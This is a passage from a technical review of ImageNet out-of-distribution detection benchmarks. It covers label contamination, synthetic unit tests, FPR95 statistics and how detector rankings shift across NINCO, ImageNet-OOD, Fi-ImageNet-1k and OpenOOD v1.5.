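The effect could be large on Fi-ImageNet-1k. EVA02-L accepts 65% of the 655 OOD images, or about 426. If all 980 ambiguous images were also OOD, FPR95 on the combined 1,635 images could range from 26%, with the detector rejecting every ambiguous image, to 86%, with it accepting them all. Neither extreme is likely, but FPR95 could differ considerably from 65%, which was measured only on the images people could identify.

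Removing doubtful images also removes pictures that show nothing recognisable, because Fi-ImageNet-1k treats them as ambiguous and NINCO requires a visible object of the OOD class. But a camera with a covered lens can produce such a picture, so Bitterwolf and colleagues supply 17 "unit tests" alongside NINCO, each with 400 synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones. They recommend reporting the unit test results separately and counting a test as failed if a detector classifies more than 10% of its images as in-distribution.

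### Size and availability

The standard error of an FPR95 measured on $n$ independent images is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The next table applies this to the four sets.

| Test set | Images | OOD classes or labels | Images per class | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | None | – | 0.4 points |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 | 92 | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 | 637 | 50 | 0.3 points |
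| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 522 | 1.3 | 2.0 points |

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested whether 655 images are enough. They drew 1,000 random subsets of that size from each of 14 other OOD sets and scored eight classifiers on them. The average FPR95 across draws stayed within 0.13 points of the value on the full set. The standard deviation across draws was typically 1.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the classifier. A set of 655 images is therefore enough to detect large differences in FPR95, but not a difference of one point.

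The number of classes can matter more than the number of images. If a detector's FPR95 has a standard deviation of 30 points across OOD classes, the average over NINCO's 64 classes estimates the average for other classes of the same kind with a standard error of $30/\sqrt{64}$, or about 3.8 points. With ImageNet-OOD's 637 classes, the standard error would be 1.2 points. Fi-ImageNet-1k has a ninth as many images as NINCO but eight times as many labels, so a few unusual classes affect its average less. The experiment with random draws could not show this, because each draw came from the same classes as the full set.

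On their code and data page, *NINCO*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein provide a single archive with three folders. `NINCO_OOD_classes` holds the main set, `NINCO_OOD_unit_tests` holds the synthetic images, and `NINCO_popular_datasets_subsamples` holds the cleaned subsets of 11 older test sets. They made each subset by removing the ID and unclear images from a 400-image audit sample.

| Older test set | Images left of 400 | Largest standard error |
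|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 2.6 points |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 2.6 points |
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 2.8 points |
| Textures | 288 | 2.9 points |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 236 | 3.3 points |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 235 | 3.3 points |
| COOD | 212 | 3.4 points |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 3.5 points |
| Species | 172 | 3.8 points |
| Places | 153 | 4.0 points |
| SSB-easy | 151 | 4.1 points |

Together they contain 2,715 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues pool them into one set, CLEAN-OOD, which gives the most weight to the sources that were cleanest to begin with. The iNaturalist plants make up 14% of the pool and SSB-easy 6%. Averaging the 11 separate scores instead weights the sources equally.

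Yang and colleagues have released ImageNet-OOD and its code. They report 31,807 images in their paper, but Rozumnyi and colleagues list 31,802, so counting the files before comparing results is worthwhile.

Fi-ImageNet-1k does not appear to be available yet. Rozumnyi and colleagues promise to release it when their paper is accepted, and a web search in early December 2026 found no download. Since all its images are in the ImageNet-1K validation set, a list of 655 file names and labels would be enough to reconstruct it. Volkov and colleagues have published the ReImageNet annotations, so others could assemble a similar pool of candidates, but they would have to repeat the checking.

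### Biases that cleaning does not remove

Choosing difficult classes for NINCO raises FPR95 above what a broader mix of images would give, as adversarial selection also does. A score on NINCO is therefore not an estimate of how often a detector fails in use. But people chose whole classes, and the paper describes no rule that keeps images because a particular network got them wrong. Without such a rule, NINCO should not be especially hard for one network, as ImageNet-O is for ResNet-50.

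Cleaning a test set does not undo adversarial selection. The 309 cleaned ImageNet-O images, which make up 11% of CLEAN-OOD, show no known class, but they were still selected because they fooled a ResNet-50.

OpenImage-O and most of NINCO come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may partly respond to an image's source. Yang and colleagues give some evidence that this matters. With a ResNet-50, ODIN (without its pixel changes) beats MSP by 0.034 in AUROC on OpenImage-O but by only 0.012 on ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on one photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the image's ViM and ReAct scores moved sharply towards OOD.

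A single photograph is weak evidence, and OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also differ in content. A better test would compare images of the same known class from two sources. For example, Food-101 and ImageNet-1K both have a pizza class. A detector unaffected by the source should have an AUROC near 0.5 between the two sets of pizza images. A much higher AUROC would mean that some of the detector's success on NINCO's Food-101 classes may come from how the photographs look rather than what they show.

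Fi-ImageNet-1k is the least affected by this problem because its OOD and ID images went through the same collection and checking. Rozumnyi and colleagues say that this shared process reduces differences in style, resolution and capture conditions but does not eliminate them.

**Wrongly accepted labels.** Fi-ImageNet-1k comes closest to repeating ImageNet-O's problem. Each of its images was included because someone wrongly accepted a known label for it. More than half (358) show something very similar to what the label names, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Other labels are stranger, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

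This selection may favour some networks, because classifiers learn from labels that people checked in the same way. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the quirks of particular networks, the selection would make the test harder for all networks without favouring any. If the training labels had the same 1.3% error rate, about 17,000 of the roughly 1.28 million training images would show an OOD object under a known label. A network trained on black-footed cats labelled as lynxes has learned to treat them as a known class.

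It is unclear whether the training set has the same errors. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* treats the two sets as made by the same procedure, so faults in one should appear in the other. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that the sets differ and make no claim about the training images.

Models that never trained on ImageNet labels offer an indirect check. Averaged over eight supervised classifiers, each with its best detector, FPR95 rises from 27.9% on NINCO to 69.7% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Averaged over eight vision-language models with a basic score, it rises from 60.9% to 79.7%. The smaller rise is consistent with supervised classifiers having learned some of the errors, but the vision-language models already had a much higher FPR95 on NINCO, which left less room for an increase. They also do badly on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so training errors cannot be the whole explanation. Searching the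 training images of a few classes for the same mistakes would be a more direct test.

The models that assist annotators can also bias a test set. NINCO may slightly favour the vision transformer that suggested classes to its inspectors, because the inspectors were more likely to miss known objects that the model failed to list. The effect is small as long as few in-distribution images remain. If an outside auditor checked 400 random NINCO images and found no known-class objects, the contamination rate would be below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, and the wrong labels could then change FPR95 by at most about 0.75 percentage points.

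The selection used for ImageNet-OOD was the opposite of adversarial. Its makers used ResNet-50 features to find the images closest to the ID data and removed some of those images and classes. This may favour ResNet-50, especially with detectors that measure distance in feature space. Few individual images seem to have been removed, but the removal of whole classes could matter more.

GPT-5.4 helped annotators name the OOD objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k. It also wrote the list of OOD class names that produced the paper's lowest FPR95, about 51%. Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute that result to the many names on the list that are closely related to known classes. But GPT-5.4 may also be better at suggesting names for objects it helped identify. Repeating the test with a list from an unrelated language model would separate the two explanations.

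## Scoring and comparing detectors on the cleaned sets

Strong detectors now do well on most of the cleaned ImageNet-1K tests, but not on Fi-ImageNet-1k. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detector scores with each of eight classifiers. The table gives the best results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, and the lowest FPR95 for each classifier, averaged over all eight.

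| Test set | Lowest FPR95, EVA02-L | Score that reached it | Highest AUROC, EVA02-L | Average lowest FPR95, eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN-OOD (pooled cleaned subsets) | 12.2% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.974 | 21.6% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.967 | 27.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO | 0.962 | 36.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.842 | 69.7% |

NECO measures how much of an image's feature vector lies along the main directions of the training features. Of the 23 classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on Fi-ImageNet-1k, DINOv3-7B had the lowest FPR95, at 64.4%.

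The AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k is less alarming than the FPR95. EVA02-L has a lower FPR95 (48.2%) on ImageNet-1K-OOD, one of the contaminated sets, than on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its AUROC is also slightly lower there (0.833). Most Fi-ImageNet-1k images score above the lowest 5% of ID images, so the detector accepts them as ID at the FPR95 threshold, but they still score below most ID images. A user willing to reject more than 5% of ID images would therefore catch more Fi-ImageNet-1k images.

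### Which scores beat MSP

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on NINCO with a wide range of classifiers. The best combination was the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, but the same score often did worse with other networks. Only the relative Mahalanobis score and two cosine scores beat MSP fairly consistently. The relative version is

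$$S(x) = -\min_c\left[d_c(z)^2 - d_0(z)^2\right],$$

where $d_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of class $c$ and $d_0$ is the distance from the centre of all training images together. If an image is unusual in a way that has nothing to do with its class, both distances grow and the difference largely cancels.

An average can also hide where a gain comes from. With the pre-trained transformer, the largest logit had a lower mean FPR95 than MSP mostly because it did better on easy classes. On hard classes the two were about equal.

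Newer scores have even less of an advantage on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows the average AUROC. In the last column, the ID images are ImageNet-Sketch drawings of known classes instead of photographs.

| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
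|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| Largest cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH-B, which removes most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest, beats MSP by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but loses to it by 0.003 on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats MSP by more than 0.009.

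These results come from networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, and they do not hold for stronger ones. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, where ID and OOD photographs went through the same collection process, replacing MSP with the best of the 21 scores raises a ResNet-50's AUROC by only 0.024. EVA02-L gains 0.098, from 0.744 to 0.842, and ConvNeXtV2-L gains 0.096. Choosing the best score after the test inflates these figures somewhat, but probably not enough to explain gains of nearly 0.1. A better score seems to help most when the network's features are good.

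### New classes or a new appearance

The sketch column shows how strongly covariate shift affects the scores. A sketch of a known class is ID, so a detector of new classes should score it above a photograph of a new class. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores the sketch lower. All nine scores have an AUROC below 0.5, and MSP has the highest.

Sketches could be further from ordinary photographs than the ImageNet-OOD images are. To check for this, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renderings of known classes. They sorted its images and those of ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by their distance from the closest ImageNet-1K photograph, measured with a network that had never trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct still rejected the renderings more readily than the images of new classes.

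They also ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5 on any OOD set. The AUROC was close to 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors marked blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID. The same experiment could supplement the total-variation test for resizing traces, because it can detect patterns that a single sum of pixel differences misses. But a high AUROC, like a difference in total variation, could also come from plain or busy subjects.

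Whether rejecting a sketch is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Some researchers want it to catch every image that the classifier gets wrong, including misclassified photographs of known classes. By that standard, MSP beats the largest logit on ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841, although the largest logit is slightly better at detecting images of new classes. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores rank new-class images almost the same, but the largest logit ranks misclassified ImageNet photographs higher. Its small lead on new classes therefore comes from accepting more photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

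### Why Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard

More than half of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images show a close relative of a known class, but this explains only part of the difficulty. Rozumnyi and colleagues scored these images and the rest separately with MCM, which is MSP applied to the similarities between an image and the class names. Averaged over eight vision-language models, FPR95 was 83.1% on the 358 close relatives and 75.6% on the other 297 images. Even the second figure is well above the 60.9% for NINCO. Those 297 images still have a shape, material or setting that once made a wrong label plausible, as with the clouds labelled "wool".

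Vision-language models do better with a list of names for things outside the known classes. The NegLabel method scores an image by the share of its total similarity that goes to the known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}.$$

Here $t_c$ are the known names, $\hat t_m$ are the negative names, and $\cos(x,t)$ is the cosine similarity between the model's features for the image and the name. Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx", a known class. If the closest negative name has a similarity of 0.25, the score is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.99, and the image passes as a known class. If the list includes "black-footed cat", with a similarity of 0.32, the score drops to $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 0.12.

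The next table gives FPR95 for SigLIP2-g, the best of the eight models, and for the average of all eight.

| Negative names | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries far from the known classes | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of known classes, from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
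| WordNet entries and close relatives together | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The true names of the OOD images | 6.0% | 13.8% |

Getting the 6.0% score requires knowing what the test contains, so it doesn't show how a detector would perform in practice. Rozumnyi and colleagues take it as evidence that the models' features are good enough and that the list of names is what limits performance.

The comparison probably overstates how much better coverage would help, because the true list is also short, with 522 names, all of which occur in the OOD set. A list of 19,600 names has many more that can match an ID photograph by accident, which lowers ID scores and therefore the threshold. Consistent with this, average FPR95 rose from about 59% to 60.9% when Rozumnyi and colleagues lengthened the GPT-5.4 list to about 74 names per class. Adding the 522 true names to the long list would show how much of the improvement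 comes from coverage alone.

The best list also depends on the test set. On the iNaturalist plants, the WordNet entries give an average FPR95 of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the close relatives. On NINCO, the two lists together give the lowest FPR95, at 40.7%.

### Blank images that strong detectors accept

A detector can do well on photographs of new classes and still accept a black image. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many such failures with NINCO's unit tests. The table gives the percentage of synthetic images accepted in five of the tests, where anything above 10% is a failure. ("Rademacher noise" sets every pixel value at random to one of two extremes.)

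| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Smooth noise | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.5 | 100 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 | 100 |
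| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 41.2 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 42.5 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, while the cosine score did so on only seven. MSP wrongly accepted 60.5% of the images in a different unit test when used with the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K.

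In the ConvNeXt rows, the cosine score rejects every black image, so the network's features contain enough information to do this, and the fault must lie in how the Mahalanobis score measures distance. One possible reason is that it adds up squared deviations over all directions in feature space, each divided by the usual variance in that direction. With 1,000 normally distributed features, a typical ID image has a squared distance of about 1,000, and 95% of ID images fall below about 1,075. A blank image lacks the variety of a photograph, so it might contribute only 0.5 in each of 999 directions. It could then be 20 standard deviations off in the last direction and still pass as ID, with a total of about 500 + 400 = 900. The cosine score does not divide by the variance, so one large deviation in a direction that normally varies a lot can change it considerably. The published results fit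 this explanation but do not test it.

The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so a detector tends to accept either all of them or none. Averaging such results into the NINCO score would make little sense. Even similar unit tests need separate reporting, because ViM on the pre-trained ConvNeXt accepts only 0.5% of single-colour images in general but every black one. A camera system could catch blank frames by checking whether the pixels vary, but that check would not catch the noise images.

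### Choices that change the reported result

Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate FPR95 for each of NINCO's 64 classes and average the results, while Rozumnyi and colleagues pool all images. If a detector accepts 90% of a class with 200 images and 10% of a class with 50, pooling gives 185/250, or 74%, but the class average is 50%. Results from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. On Fi-ImageNet-1k the choice should matter little, because most labels have only one image.

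Either average hides classes that a detector misses almost completely. With the pre-trained ViT and the Mahalanobis score, the best combination of 2023, FPR95 was 98% for the Galápagos fur seal, 91% for the cat-faced spider and 84% for donuts. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for each class, so readers can look up the kinds of image they expect to encounter.

A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K may have learned some OOD classes by name, but this does not necessarily help it detect them. A ViT classifier with ImageNet-21K labels called 92% of the fur seal photographs "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion", yet the detector built on a ViT with the same pre-training accepted almost all of them as in-distribution.

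On Fi-ImageNet-1k, pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered the best FPR95 in all seven pairs of otherwise matching classifiers, by 4.7 points on average. The benefit could come from having seen the OOD classes or from more varied training. Pre-training a network on ImageNet-21K with the OOD classes removed would separate these two explanations. ImageNet-21K labels are not essential, however, since DINOv3-7B, which was trained without them, has the lowest FPR95. A paper should not credit a detector score with a lead that comes from the network's pre-training.

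With 655 images, the 95% confidence interval for FPR95 extends at most 3.9 points each way. For EVA02-L's FPR95 of 65.0%, it extends about 3.7 points each way. The two best scores for each classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k differ by at most 2.8 points, so their order is uncertain.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two detectors are equally good, because both scored the same images. A paired comparison is more sensitive. If detector A alone accepts $b$ of the $n$ images and detector B alone accepts $c$, the difference in FPR95 is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

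$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 40$, $c = 20$ and $n = 655$, the difference is 3.1 points and the standard error is 1.2. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.7 to 5.4 points. B is probably better, even though the separate intervals for the two detectors would overlap. Publishing each image's score lets others make this calculation.

Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 scores to show how hard a test set is, which is reasonable, but a user who has to choose a detector in advance may do worse. NECO is the best score for EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD, but a user who chose it for that reason would get an FPR95 of 71.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, worse than the 70.5% of plain MSP. For DINOv3-7B, FPR95 on the same set is 64.4% with relative Mahalanobis++ but 93.0% with the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

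Choosing the best score for each test set also exaggerates the differences between sets. For EVA02-L, Fi-ImageNet-1k is 16.8 points harder than the hardest older set when each set uses its best score, but 12.0 points harder when both use relative Mahalanobis++.

Some of the vision-language settings, including the number of WordNet entries and the prompt for the 500 outlier categories, were also chosen using results on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself. Fixing the score and its settings on separate images and then running the test once would give a fairer estimate.

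### Contaminated sets in OpenOOD v1.5

Many researchers avoid these choices by using a standard benchmark, but the most common one, OpenOOD v1.5, still contains wrong labels. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues divide its OOD sets into a "near" group (SSB-hard and NINCO) and a "far" group (the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O). They average AUROC within each group, so SSB-hard, where 41.6% of images contain known classes, accounts for half of the near result. Textures, where 25.6% of images do, accounts for a third of the far result.

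Zhang and colleagues knew about all three kinds of fault. They left out LSUN-resize and TinyImageNet-resize because of their artefacts, and they criticise another library for including ImageNet-O. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 that overlap with the in-distribution classes. They don't describe any similar cleaning of SSB-hard or Textures, although they cite the paper that measured the contamination.

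To illustrate the effect, the table averages EVA02-L's lowest FPR95 over the sets in each group, first as published and then with the cleaned subsets in place of the full sets. NINCO is the same in both columns.

| OpenOOD v1.5 group | Full sets | Cleaned subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Near: SSB-hard, NINCO | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| Far: iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O | 9.4% | 4.8% |

The subsets are small and the best score differs between some of the sets, so these figures are rough. Even so, wrong labels seem to account for about half of the FPR95 in the far group.

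Mislabelled images could also affect the ranking of detectors. On the near group, with a ResNet-50, ReAct has an AUROC of 0.774, temperature scaling (MSP with rescaled logits) 0.771 and relative Mahalanobis 0.770. These averages differ by at most 0.004, which corresponds to a difference of 0.008 on SSB-hard alone, so the order could reverse if the detectors responded slightly differently to the mislabelled images in that set.

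Wrong labels can also distort the grouping of test sets, because Zhang and colleagues call a set near or far according to how well detectors do on it, and wrong labels make a set look harder. SSB-hard probably still belongs in the near group, because EVA02-L's lowest FPR95 on the cleaned subset of SSB-hard is 24.0%, which is higher than on NINCO.

OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning and requires that tuning and test classes do not overlap. OpenImage-O has no class labels with which to check this. The tuning images also share a source with one of the three far sets, which may favour detectors that respond to that source.

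The October 2024 journal version keeps this composition, and its plans for version 2 concern new tasks such as object detection and language processing. De la Jara and colleagues still used the same five sets in July 2026. The benchmark publishes results for each set separately, so readers can already look at NINCO and OpenImage-O alone. Researchers testing their own detector can replace SSB-hard and Textures with the cleaned subsets that come with NINCO.

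### Rankings on other ID data

A ranking of detectors on cleaned OOD images may not hold for other ID data. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven scores on CLIP, a vision-language model, with 17 ID datasets. The table shows FPR95 in percent for six of these datasets. GL-MCM extends MCM by also comparing parts of the image with the class names.

| ID data | MSP | Largest logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
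|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 15 | 70 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 36 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
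| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

NegLabel is best on ImageNet-1K and worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Mahalanobis has the lowest mean FPR95 but is close to useless on ImageNet-1K. Every score has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. The means leave out a texture dataset because some of its pictures also appear in the OOD images.

De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals by splitting CLIP's output into two parts. The *level* is an image's similarity to its best-matching class name, and the *sharpness* is the difference between that similarity and the average over all names. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three names, and another has 0.22, 0.12 and 0.12. They have the same sharpness and the same MCM score, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax, but their largest logits are clearly different.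 On CUB-200 the level separates birds from other images almost perfectly, so the largest logit has an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On ImageNet-1K, where the sharpness is more informative, MCM is better by 14 points.

Contamination can't be ruled out in this study, because most of the ID datasets share one pool of OOD images that nobody filtered for each dataset's classes. Seven of NINCO's 64 classes come from Food-101 and four from Caltech-101, and both are among the 17 ID datasets. For example, a photograph of a donut is OOD for ImageNet-1K but ID for Food-101. If the five OOD sources have equal weight and NINCO's classes are about the same size, the images from its Food-101 classes make up roughly 2% of the pool, so they can change FPR95 by only about two percentage points. Overlap with the other sources could increase that effect.

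The main reversal also appears where each ID dataset has its own OOD sets. In a separate test on the full OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks, Mahalanobis had a higher FPR95 than NegLabel for ImageNet-1K (96.6% versus 46.2%) but a lower one for CIFAR-100 (37.7% versus 88.7%). Wrong labels in SSB-hard and Textures can't explain differences that large.

Changing the model can also change the ranking. When De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two other vision-language models, the best of five scores changed in 7 of 13 settings. As a partial remedy, they convert a detector's score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among ID images and use the lowest of the three, so an image passes only if all three look normal. On five benchmarks, this reduced the gap between the best and worst of five scores from 29.9 points of FPR95 to 3.3. But they developed the method on smaller versions of the same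 benchmarks, and it made some results worse with other models.

They recommend testing detectors again whenever the ID data or the model changes. If the ID classes change, testers who use NINCO or another set cleaned for ImageNet-1K also have to check its images against the new classes.
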